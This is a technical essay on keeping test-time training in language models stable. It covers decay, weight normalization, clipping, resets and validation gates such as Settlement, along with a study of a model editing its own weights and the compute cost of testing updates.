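Decay hurts recall on the passkey task, where DeltaNet, which has no decay, does best. At 8,000 tokens, DeltaNet found 98.8 percent of the passkeys, compared with 91.8 percent for Gated DeltaNet and 30.4 percent for Mamba2. But on the number task, Gated DeltaNet did far better than DeltaNet. Yang and colleagues explain that a memory without decay fills up until each part of it holds several items at once, making any one item hard to retrieve. Some forgetting can therefore help a memory keep the detail that matters, but only up to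 a point, as Gated DeltaNet's score on the number task dropped to 29.6 percent when the text doubled to 8,000 tokens.

Letting α vary also weakens the guarantee, because the ceiling of 20 holds only if α never rises above 0.95. If a layer has learned to keep α near 1 for a long passage, it has almost no ceiling there, so its stability depends on how the outer loop trained it.

Later designs control forgetting more finely. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) describes a variant called KDA that gives each channel of the memory its own decay. The paper's own design also separates how much old content the layer erases from how much new content it writes. Decay can also come from the inner loss. If the loss includes a penalty of λ/2 times the squared norm of W, each gradient step multiplies the old memory by 1 − ηλ. Falcon uses this kind of decay.

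### Why network memories are harder to bound

The largest safe step in a matrix memory depends only on the key, which the layer can normalize in advance, but in a network with several layers it also depends on the current fast weights.

The smallest example is a network that multiplies its input by a and then by b. Suppose it should return 1 for an input of 1, so any weights with ab = 1 are perfect. Close to such weights, gradient steps on the squared error (with the usual factor of ½) are stable only if

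η < 2/(a² + b²)

The learning rate limit is 1 for a = b = 1 and about 0.08 for a = 0.2 and b = 5. The two networks return the same output for every input, but a learning rate of 0.5 is safe for the first and makes the second diverge.

Decay doesn't give a simple upper bound on a network's weights either. The argument for matrices relied on each write adding at most a fixed amount, but in a network the gradient for weight a contains weight b and vice versa, so larger weights lead to larger steps. If a and b have both reached 10 and η is 0.1, one step moves each of them by 99, while a decay of 5 percent removes only 0.5.

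Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Training Done Right*, therefore control the size of the weights directly. They introduced LaCT, whose memory is a small network with three matrices, and they describe repeated updates as prone to either exploding magnitudes or fading memory. After each gradient step, LaCT rescales the weights along their input dimension to a fixed length:

W ← normalize(W − g)

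where g is the update computed from the current chunk. They compare this to the normalization inside a transformer, which keeps signals at a steady scale as they pass through many layers. Here the many steps follow one another in time.

Rescaling keeps the weights bounded by construction, without a separate decay term, but it also causes forgetting indirectly. Suppose a set of weights has length 1 and the layer adds a write of length 1 at right angles to them. The result has length √2, so rescaling it to length 1 reduces the old content to 71 percent of its strength. Ten such writes leave about 3 percent, while ten writes of length 0.1 leave about 95 percent. The amount of forgetting therefore depends on how large the writes are compared with the weights.

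### Batches of tokens

A gradient from one token can be large or misleading by chance. Tandon and colleagues warn that single-token steps can easily make gradients explode, so TTT-E2E averages gradients over about 1,000 tokens before each step. If the errors from different tokens were independent, this would cut the noise by a factor of about 32. Real tokens are related, so the reduction is smaller.

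Large batches also use the hardware more efficiently. LaCT uses chunks of 2,048 tokens or more, and up to a million for sets of images. According to *Test-Time Training Done Right*, earlier methods that updated every 16 or 64 tokens often used less than 5 percent of a graphics processor's peak speed, while LaCT reached up to 70 percent.

How a layer combines the gradients in a batch affects stability. Suppose the same key of length 1 appears five times in a batch and η is 0.5. Updating after each token would leave about 3 percent of the error. If the layer instead computes all five gradients at the starting weights and adds them, the update multiplies the error by 1 − 5 × 0.5 = −1.5, so the error grows by half. Averaging the gradients halves the error, so the update is stable. A version of Falcon that learns from a window of recent tokens averages its gradients and divides the step by a number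 that increases when many keys in the window point the same way.

Batches that are too long reduce the benefit of learning. On texts of 8,000 tokens, TTT-E2E with 760 million parameters had a loss of 2.805 nats with batches of 1,000 tokens and 2.825 with a single batch of 8,000, because no update could take effect before the text ended. Tandon and colleagues found batches below 1,000 too slow and unstable to study properly. The model also needs attention over at least one full batch, because the fast weights don't yet contain anything from the tokens in that batch.

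Chunking can also discard useful timing. LaCT averages the momentum settings of all the tokens in a chunk, so it loses the difference between a token at the start and one at the end. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) presents a formula that keeps each token's own learning rate, momentum and decay while still processing the chunk in parallel. It computes all the gradients from the weights at the start of the chunk, and gives exactly the same final weights as applying those gradients one token at a time. In ordinary language modeling, the resulting model did about as well as earlier methods. In a passkey test, it stayed above 90 percent accuracy on texts eight times as long as those in training, where the accuracy of earlier chunk-based methods collapsed. This is evidence of better retention over long texts, but the test measures little beyond recall of one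 stored detail.

### Limiting the size of a step

Clipping sets a maximum length for the gradient. If the gradient is longer than a chosen limit c, the system shortens it to length c without changing its direction:

g ← g × min(1, c/‖g‖)

Clipping keeps one strange passage from moving the weights by more than ηc. After 105 steps, the weights can have moved at most 105ηc from where they started, and usually less because some steps cancel others. Luo and colleagues clipped every step in their TTT-E2E experiments, but their closed loops still collapsed.

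Muon, an optimization algorithm, changes the shape of a step as well as its size. We can write any matrix gradient as a sum of separate patterns, each with its own strength:

g = USVᵀ

The matrix S contains the strengths, and U and V contain the patterns. Muon replaces g with approximately UVᵀ, which keeps the patterns and gives them all a strength of 1. If one pattern in the gradient is a hundred times as strong as another, both have about the same strength in the update.

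In LaCT, Muon makes the update numerically stable because the overall size of the gradient no longer matters. Each token's learning rate sets only its relative importance within the chunk. But Muon also strengthens weak patterns, which may be noise. And its step stays the same size until the gradient is exactly zero, whereas an ordinary gradient step on squared error shrinks as the memory fits its data better.

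The language models in *Universal Test-Time Training* (2026) still use this combination of momentum, Muon and rescaled weights. The paper's models that generate new views of a scene leave out momentum and Muon, which suggests that the best constraints depend on the task.

### Which weights can change?

Designers can also protect a model's knowledge by freezing most of its weights. TTT-E2E updates only the MLPs in the last quarter of the network's blocks. It freezes the attention layers, normalization layers and embeddings, which turn tokens into vectors. Tandon and colleagues report that updating these parts during use made the outer loop unstable.

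Tandon and colleagues chose to update the last quarter of the layers mainly as a compromise between memory and computation. They compared updating the last 1, 3, 6 and 12 layers of a 24-layer model. With only 1 or 3, the model didn't benefit from longer texts the way full attention does. With 6, it did, and 12 performed about as well as 6 but required more computation. The experiment measured prediction on books, so it doesn't show whether updating fewer layers is safer.

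Each updated block also contains a second MLP with fixed weights, which Tandon and colleagues call "safe" storage for what the model learned before use. They narrowed the MLPs throughout the network to keep the total number of parameters the same. With updates switched off, the modified network had nearly the same loss as an ordinary transformer, at 2.825 and 2.827 nats, so adding the second MLP did no visible harm. Their comparisons of window size, batch size and number of layers don't test how much old knowledge the second MLP preserves, and they caution that these design choices may suit only their own experiments.

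Keeping a layer fixed protects its weights, but the model's predictions also depend on the layers that change. The released 3-billion-parameter TTT-E2E model has fixed layers, but Luo and colleagues' closed loop still made it worse at predicting human-written text. A low-rank adapter can also change any answer while it is attached.

Another option is to let the weights change but keep pulling them back towards their starting values W₀:

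W ← W₀ + λ(W − W₀)

With λ = 0.9, six pulls without a new update reduce the weights' distance from their starting values to 53 percent of what it was. This works like decay, except that the weights move towards their starting values instead of zero. Decay towards zero suits a memory that starts empty, but it would gradually erase what an MLP already stores from years of collected text. *Fast Spatial Memory with Elastic Test-Time Training* (2026) applies a related idea to LaCT, keeping anchor weights as a stable reference for the fast weights.

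Parts of a model can also change at different speeds. In TTT-E2E, the attention window takes in every token, the fast weights change about once every 1,000 tokens, and the slow weights never change during use. Tandon and colleagues compare the window to short-term memory and the fast weights to long-term memory. Google's Nested Learning develops this idea by giving different parts of the memory different update rates. A part that changes rarely can average over more text and keep older content, while a faster part follows the current passage. This mainly helps retention, and a slow part that learns from bad text will also retain the damage for longer.

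### How long should updates last?

A reset removes useful updates along with harmful ones. *Universal Test-Time Training* resets the fast weights between sequences, which makes sense if the next text is unrelated. A model that writes continuously has no boundary between sequences, so someone has to choose how often to reset.

Luo and colleagues tried two intervals in their closed loop with the 125-million-parameter model. The gap in the table is the difference in final loss between each run and the control, which discarded all updates from generated text.

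| Reset of the fast weights | Final gap, in nats | Rise between measurements near the end, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 3.01 | 0.134 |
| Every 32 chunks | 1.92 | 0.062 |
| Every 8 chunks | 0.175 | 0.006 |

Resetting every eight chunks removed 94 percent of the gap. Resetting every 32 chunks left almost two thirds of it, and the loss was still rising. One likely reason is that a reset restored the original weights but did not clear the text from the attention window. If the model had already begun to repeat itself, several thousand repetitive tokens remained in the window after the reset, and the model then began to learn from whatever it wrote next.

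Some of the remaining 0.175 nats may not be damage, because a reset also erased what the model had learned from the human-written opening of each book, while the control kept that learning.

Luo and colleagues ran the model on human-written text to measure how much of the updates' benefit is lost by resetting. Keeping every update lowered the loss by 0.085 nats, while resetting every eight chunks lowered it by 0.0375 nats, or 44 percent as much. We would expect this if useful information takes more than eight chunks to build up.

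The best interval therefore depends on where the text comes from, and a fixed schedule doesn't adjust for this. RDumb loses little at each reset because its image classifier adapts quickly to new kinds of damage. A language model following a long book can lose more. Luo and colleagues also tried leaving the weights unchanged and discouraging repeated words as the model wrote. This reduced the final gap to 0.88 nats, so it helped less than the shorter reset interval but more than the longer one.

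### A small change can do more harm than a large one

Clipping, decay towards the starting weights and resets all limit how far the weights can move. A system can monitor this distance without independent data, so it would be a convenient warning sign if it were a good measure of danger. Luo and colleagues tested whether it is by comparing four runs of the same 125-million-parameter model, with results averaged over eight books. They measured distance as the change in the fast weights, expressed as a percentage of their original norm.

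| Updates that the model kept | Distance moved | Final loss on human-written text, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| From its own text, in a closed loop | 0.86% | 6.51 |
| From the human-written opening only | 0.50% | 3.68 |
| From a frozen model's text | 1.39% | 3.75 |
| From human-written text throughout | 1.76% | 3.32 |

The model that learned from a frozen writer moved much farther than the one in the closed loop, but its predictions worsened far less, and the model that moved farthest of all made the best predictions.

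The distance measures only how much the weights changed, and whether an update helps with other text depends largely on the direction of the change. The closed loop's weights may also have moved less because repetitive text is easy to predict and gives the model little to correct. In that case, a small movement late in a run could be a sign of trouble.

Smaller steps don't solve the problem either. When Luo and colleagues cut each update to a quarter of its usual size in another set of closed loops, the final loss was still 0.90 nats above the control. Smaller steps can delay the feedback, but the model still learns from text that its own updates have changed.

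A limit based only on how far the weights move can stop the wrong run. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, a 1 percent limit would have stopped the model that was improving most and let the collapsing one continue.

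## What does it take to put a test back before each update?

Several methods now add a test to test-time training, but they don't all test the update. Some check the answer the model is about to learn from, and others check the solution it finds after learning.

### Checking the training data

TTRL trains a model on its most common answer, which may be wrong. *Continuous Self-Improvement of Large Language Models by Test-time Training* (Moradi, Mudur and colleagues, 2025) replaces the vote with a verifier, a second model that judges mathematical reasoning. The method, VDS-TTT, samples 2 to 16 solutions to each question and has the verifier score each one. If the best score reaches a threshold, usually 0.99, the system trains a low-rank adapter on the highest-scoring solution. Otherwise it skips the question.

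Suppose four solutions to a question score 0.31, 0.87, 0.992 and 0.995. The system trains on the last one. If the best score had been 0.87, it would not have trained on any of them. For hard AIME competition problems, Moradi and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.9 because the stricter one would have discarded most of the data.

A verifier can also pick the final answer without any training. The table separates the effect of this selection from that of the weight updates for Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. The last three columns show accuracy in percent.

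| Model and test | Solutions sampled | Original model | Verifier picks the answer | VDS-TTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, Math-500 | 2 | 20.8 | 24.0 | 28.0 |
| 1 billion, Math-500 | 16 | 20.8 | 36.8 | 37.2 |
| 3 billion, AIME | 2 | 14.5 | 18.0 | 24.7 |
| 3 billion, AIME | 16 | 14.5 | 22.9 | 27.6 |

On Math-500 with 16 samples, the verifier accounts for nearly all of the gain. The updates contribute more on the AIME problems, and also when the system samples only two solutions.

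The comparison with TTRL is close. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, VDS-TTT scored higher on two competition tests and lower on Math-500, where TTRL reached 61.8 percent and VDS-TTT 54.2. The three-test average is 34.2 percent for VDS-TTT and 32.5 for TTRL. (The paper prints 38.3 for VDS-TTT, which doesn't match its own three scores.)

The verifier never checks the updated weights. A correct solution can still produce a harmful update, for instance if the learning rate is too high, and the adapter carries that update over to the next question. Moradi and colleagues also repeated the whole procedure several times, and results improved further before leveling off. But their stopping rule uses the model's measured accuracy, which a deployed system wouldn't have. They also name the verifier's training as a limit, because it covers only mathematics.

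### Checking the updated weights

Settlement, a method from Luo and colleagues, tests the update itself. Let W be the current fast weights, δ a proposed change and q a human-written passage that played no part in computing δ. The rule is

keep δ if L(q; W + δ) ≤ L(q; W)

where L is the loss on the passage. This is an ordinary gate with a margin of zero, and it works as follows:

1. The model computes an update from a chunk of text but doesn't apply it yet.
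2. The system waits for a new human-written passage. If none arrives, it uses stored text from the opening of the stream.
3. It measures the loss on that passage with the current weights and again with the proposed ones, without training on the passage.
4. It keeps the update if the loss doesn't rise.

Luo and colleagues ran Settlement in the closed loops that had badly damaged their models. The table gives the final gap to the control, which discarded every update from generated text.

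| | 125 million parameters | 760 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Updates from generated text that passed | 22 of 936 | 18 of 312 |
| Final gap with every update kept, in nats | 3.18 | 1.26 |
| Final gap with Settlement, in nats | 0.07 | −0.02 |

Both gaps with Settlement are statistically indistinguishable from zero. But a gate that rejected every update would also score zero, so this result alone doesn't show that the test would accept a good update.

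A second experiment used only streams of human-written text. Compared with rejecting every update, Settlement lowered the loss by 0.053 nats by accepting 89 of 113 updates, while accepting all of them lowered it by 0.045 nats. The test therefore kept most of the useful learning, and rejecting about a fifth of the updates slightly improved the result.

### Why updates have to pass one at a time

Several updates may be waiting when a test passage arrives. Comparing each one with the current weights and then applying all that pass is convenient but can fail badly.

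Suppose a model has one weight, currently 0, and its loss is half the squared distance from 1. Three chunks each produce an update that raises the weight by 1. Each update alone lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0, so all three pass. Applying all three moves the weight to 3 and raises the loss to 2.

Luo and colleagues saw this happen on human-written text. All 113 updates passed when the gate compared each one with the same starting weights. Applying their sum left the loss 1.09 nats higher than making no updates, whereas ordinary training on the same kind of text had lowered it by 0.034 nats. Settlement avoids the problem by adding each accepted update to the weights before it tests the next.

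### Would it be enough to refuse generated text?

Settlement rejected nearly every update from generated text and accepted most of the others. A system could get a similar result by recording where each chunk came from and never learning from its own output. Luo and colleagues call this Source Masking. When the source labels were correct, it slightly outperformed Settlement (a final loss of 3.807 nats compared with 3.820), and it needs no test passes.

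They then gave both methods increasingly inaccurate labels.

| Wrong labels | Source Masking, final loss in nats | Settlement, final loss in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.807 | 3.820 |
| 21% | 3.838 | 3.829 |
| 39% | 3.858 | 3.822 |
| 62% | 3.924 | 3.827 |
| 100% | 4.254 | 3.824 |

Settlement's advantage is statistically clear only at 39 percent and above. With every label wrong, it still accepted all 120 updates from human-written text and none of the 219 from generated text. This is puzzling because Settlement relies on the labels to find human-written text for the test, and the experiment doesn't explain it.

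Error rates this high seem unlikely in an ordinary chat, since the system can log every word it writes. It can't reliably detect whether another model wrote a document that a user provides, but errors there may matter less. In Luo and colleagues' frozen-writer experiment, generated text did little harm when the learner's updates couldn't affect what it read next. For a model that reads documents and writes replies, excluding its own replies from training is probably the better first choice.

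### Agents that learn from their own actions

Source labels don't help when an agent's training data consists entirely of its own actions, because filtering by source would keep all of the data or none of it. In this setting, Settlement evaluates updates by the agent's success at tasks instead of its loss on text.

In the WebShop experiment, keeping every update had lowered the share of fully correct purchases from 16.0 to 10.5 percent. Settlement collected updates in a temporary copy of the model while the current version continued doing the shopping tasks. Every 25 tasks, it compared the two versions' average reward on ten validation tasks and kept the copy only if the copy's reward was higher. Across five runs, it accepted 10 of 180 blocks of updates, and the share of fully correct purchases rose to 18.5 percent.

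This is weaker evidence for the test than it looks. A learner that kept every update without testing it, but trained on a frozen model's actions, reached 18.0 percent. The validation and final tasks also came from the same pool, and the experiment didn't prevent overlap between them.

ALFWorld is a clearer case because keeping every update there could leave the agent unable to complete any tasks. Luo and colleagues had the current model and the temporary copy attempt the same 20 household tasks, usually after every 25 tasks in the stream. The copy replaced the current model only if it completed more of the 20 tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over three runs in which each weight change was multiplied by 8.

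| Policy | Tasks in unfamiliar settings | All 274 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | 86.8 | 82.1 |
| Every update kept | 27.6 | 43.9 |
| Settlement | 91.0 | 83.8 |

Settlement accepted 12 of 36 blocks and avoided the severe failures. It did slightly better than making no updates, but Luo and colleagues say that three runs don't establish a reliable gain.

A robot's camera keeps supplying new images that can serve as test data. VANE, a method by Ji and colleagues (2026) for models that control robots from images and instructions, validates its visual updates on later observations, according to Luo and colleagues. These observations aren't fully independent of the model, because the robot's actions partly determine what its camera sees next, but the model can't write them directly as it can write text.

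### Rewarding useful lessons

Another approach moves the test back into training. SEAL, from researchers at MIT, teaches a model to write its own training data, called self-edits, which sometimes include instructions such as the learning rate to use. (Guo and colleagues' gate for game-playing programs is a different system with the same name.)

The Brighter Side of News' *MIT researchers teach AI models to learn from their own notes* describes the procedure. The model reads a passage and writes several self-edits, such as lists of facts that follow from it. The system trains a low-rank adapter on each self-edit and then asks the updated model questions about the passage, which it can no longer see. If e is a self-edit, U(θ, e) the model after training on it and s the score on the questions, the reward in simplified form is

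1 if s(U(θ, e)) > s(θ), and 0 otherwise

The system discards the self-edits that don't help and fine-tunes the model on those that do, so the model becomes more likely to write useful ones. In one experiment, a model with 7 billion parameters answered about 33 percent of questions correctly without adaptation, and training on the original passages barely improved this. So a model's loss on a text can fall without the model getting much better at answering questions about it.

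Unlike the verifier in VDS-TTT, this reward measures how training on the data affects the model. But computing each reward requires a short training run and a set of questions with known answers. Once SEAL has taught the model to write self-edits, the system can use it on new passages without testing each update, and then the evidence again covers only how updates perform on average. The outer loop in TTT-E2E has the same limitation, although it trains the model's starting weights instead of its ability to write good self-edits.

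### Checking the solution instead of the model

Some systems train a model while they search for one exceptionally good solution. *HarnessTTT* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, TTT-Discover, which works on a single scientific or engineering problem at a time. The model proposes solutions, an evaluator scores them, and reinforcement learning uses the scores to update the model. The published setup makes 25,600 attempts per problem, in 50 rounds of 512.

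A bad update does limited harm here because the goal is one excellent solution, and the system can store the best so far. The model could get worse in round 40 without affecting the record set in round 39. A rising record is therefore weak evidence that the model is improving. If a frozen model's scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of 10 attempts would average about 0.91 and the best of 100 about 0.99.

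In Ma and colleagues' system, one model writes a harness, the prompts, tools and code through which another model works. The model that uses the harness stays frozen, while the one that writes it learns from the resulting scores. The system replaces its best solution only with a strictly better one, so its best score can't fall. Ma and colleagues likewise note that this doesn't show the harness writer has improved, so they compared it with a frozen harness writer, which did worse. This is good evidence that the training helped overall, although the system doesn't test individual weight updates.

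SIA changes both the model's weights and its harness, which gives it more ways to improve. But if the score rises after both have changed, the score alone isn't enough to tell which change was responsible. To separate their effects, the system would have to test the old weights with the new harness and the new weights with the old harness.

### A model that edits its own weights

All the methods so far change weights with gradient steps. Fan, He and colleagues (2026) removed the gradient steps in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*. They gave Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, access to its own weights and asked it to write code that would make it better at mathematics. This is a propose-test-accept cycle in which the model's weights take the place of AlphaEvolve's program.

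In each session, the model starts with its graded answers to a set of practice problems. It can run code on the weights, read the network's internal signals, and run itself up to 20 times. It can also request a paired test, in which the original and edited versions answer the same problems with the same random seeds. Averaging the difference over the problems removes much of the noise caused by differences in problem difficulty.

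In the main protocol, the researchers' software also tests the finished edit on 256 reserved problems that the model can't access. It reports the result to the model, which then submits or withdraws the edit. The table shows the five of the first eight sessions that reached this check. In the other three, the model kept no edit.

| Session | Change on reserved problems, in points | Decision | Change on 490 new problems, in points |
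|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.5 | Submit | +0.5 |
| 2 | +6.6 | Submit | +4.0 |
| 5 | +0.2 | Withdraw | Not tested |
| 6 | +0.2 | Withdraw | Not tested |
| 8 | +2.5 | Submit | +6.6 |

The best edit raised accuracy from 57.2 to 63.8 percent. Session 1's gain of 0.5 points could easily be chance. The check was useful for rejecting edits that did nothing, but it was poor at predicting how much an accepted edit would help, since sessions 1 and 8 had the same score on the reserved problems. One reason for the poor predictions may be that the check allowed only 4,096 tokens per answer, while the final evaluation allowed 16,384.

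Session 8's edit only added 0.5 to one setting in all 48 of Qwen3.5's Gated DeltaNet layers, which, according to the model's explanation, makes their memory decay faster. The share of answers that ran out of tokens fell from 33.6 to 26.1 percent. Since that drop is about as large as the gain in accuracy, the edit may mostly help the model finish within the token limit, and its benefit could shrink if the limit were higher.

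### How much does this self-editing show?

Fan and colleagues say that the accuracy of the model in use only rises over the eight sessions. But each session starts from the original weights, and the check compares each edit with the original model rather than the one in use. An edit that beat the original by 2 points could therefore have replaced one that beat it by 4. That didn't happen in these sessions, but the procedure allows it. The gains also don't accumulate, because each new edit replaces the last.

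A model that chooses the test for its own edits can miss the damage they do. In an earlier protocol with no outside check, a smaller version with 9 billion parameters added random noise to some of its weights and submitted an edit that lowered its accuracy from 47.5 percent to zero. It had tested the edit only on problems that the original model already got wrong, so the test could not detect a loss of accuracy.

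A test can also approve an edit that is much worse than it could have been. Fan and colleagues damaged one matrix in a copy of the 27-billion-parameter model, which then solved none of 200 problems. The undamaged model found the matrix and repaired the copy enough to solve 33 percent, but its edit also changed 19 other matrices. The change to the damaged matrix alone would have brought the copy to 55 percent, close to the original model's 58.5. The full edit passed because the model compared the repaired copy with the damaged one, which had solved nothing.

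The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) notes that the study hadn't been peer reviewed and that the newspaper had found no independent replication as of November 26, 2026. The self-editing experiments tested one model family on mathematics problems. Fan and colleagues recommend that a person approve every version a model makes of itself.

### How much computation does a test add?

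As a common rule of thumb, running a neural network with N parameters takes about 2N operations per token, because each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. A training step takes about 6N operations per token, 2N for the prediction and 4N for computing the gradients.

A test like Settlement's has to run the old and new weights on the same passage. If the passage is as long as the source text, this adds

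2N + 2N = 4N

operations per token, or two thirds of the cost of the training step. Testing on a passage four times as long would reduce the noise but add 16N, which is more than two and a half times the cost of the step.

The system can often avoid part of this computation. If a user sends a new document, the model has to process it with the current weights anyway, so only the run with the proposed weights is extra. That lowers the added compute to 2N, or one third. If several updates are waiting to be tested on the same passage, the system already has the loss of the latest accepted version and needs only one new run for each further update.

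The test adds 83 percent to the compute of a step, instead of 67, if the fast weights are only in the last quarter of the network, as in TTT-E2E. The gradient calculation can then stop after that quarter, which reduces its compute from 4N to about N and that of the whole step to 3N. In the test, both versions share the first three quarters of the network. Running that part once takes 1.5N, and running the last quarter twice takes another N, for a total of 2.5N. The test takes less compute than before, but the step's compute has fallen by a larger proportion.

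These estimates leave out the compute used to compare tokens in attention, which grows with the length of the context. They also don't apply to tests that require the model to complete tasks. In ALFWorld, each of the 12 decisions in a run involved 20 attempts by each of two models, for a total of 480 test attempts in a stream of only 274 tasks.

### Finding evidence and keeping it fresh

Computation may be easier to supply than good test data. Luo and colleagues' language models learned from books and were tested on human-written text from books, so the tests resembled the outcome that mattered. A model that writes software for six hours may encounter no suitable human-written text. Testing it on passages from a novel would probably reveal a collapse into repetition, but might not reveal that it had become worse at using a programming library.

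The loss on ordinary text also can't show whether an update has weakened the model's refusals. Adding harmful requests to the test could reveal this, but every such addition requires more data and computation.

Reusing the test data also makes the test less reliable, a problem that also affects PACE and TRUST. Suppose 100 updates have no average effect on other text, but each changes the loss on one stored passage by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.01 nats. About half lower that loss, by about 0.008 nats on average, and pass the test. If these changes add up, the measured loss falls by about 0.4 nats while predictions of other text don't improve.

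Settlement therefore uses newly arrived text when possible. It tests the waiting updates on a passage before training the model on it, because training first would favor weights that already fit the passage. In a long closed loop, no new text arrives, so the system has to keep reusing its stored text.

### Waiting for the result

When an update has to be tested first, the model keeps using its old weights while it waits for suitable evidence, whereas an ordinary test-time update can take effect as soon as the model has computed it.

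The delay from testing an update matters most when the weights serve as memory. The 125-million-parameter TTT-E2E model can attend to the latest 8 chunks of 1,024 tokens. If testing delays a chunk's update by more than 8 chunks, the chunk leaves the attention window before the weights have stored anything from it. The model then can't access that information until the update passes the test, and loses it permanently if the update fails.

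Some fast-weight layers update too often to test each update individually. A TTT layer that updates every 16 tokens makes about 8,000 updates while reading 128,000 tokens, and a network may contain many such layers. Testing each update on even a short passage would take far more computation than reading the document. A designer could instead test a long series of updates together, but then a few harmful updates could cause the system to reject many useful ones.

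### Useful updates that fail the test

Sometimes the test doesn't measure what makes an update useful. Suppose an agent writes a plan for a long project, and the user wants it to remember the plan after the text leaves the context window. An update that stores the plan may not help the model predict an unrelated page of human writing, and may make its predictions slightly worse. Settlement would reject that update even if it preserved exactly what the user needed.

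Luo and colleagues' evaluation doesn't measure this loss, because it doesn't test whether the model remembers what it wrote. The 914 rejections among 936 updates from generated text were good for predicting books, but some might have been bad for remembering a plan. Finding out would require a test that includes questions about the earlier text as well as passages from elsewhere. The designer would then have to decide how much general ability the model may lose in exchange for each thing it remembers.
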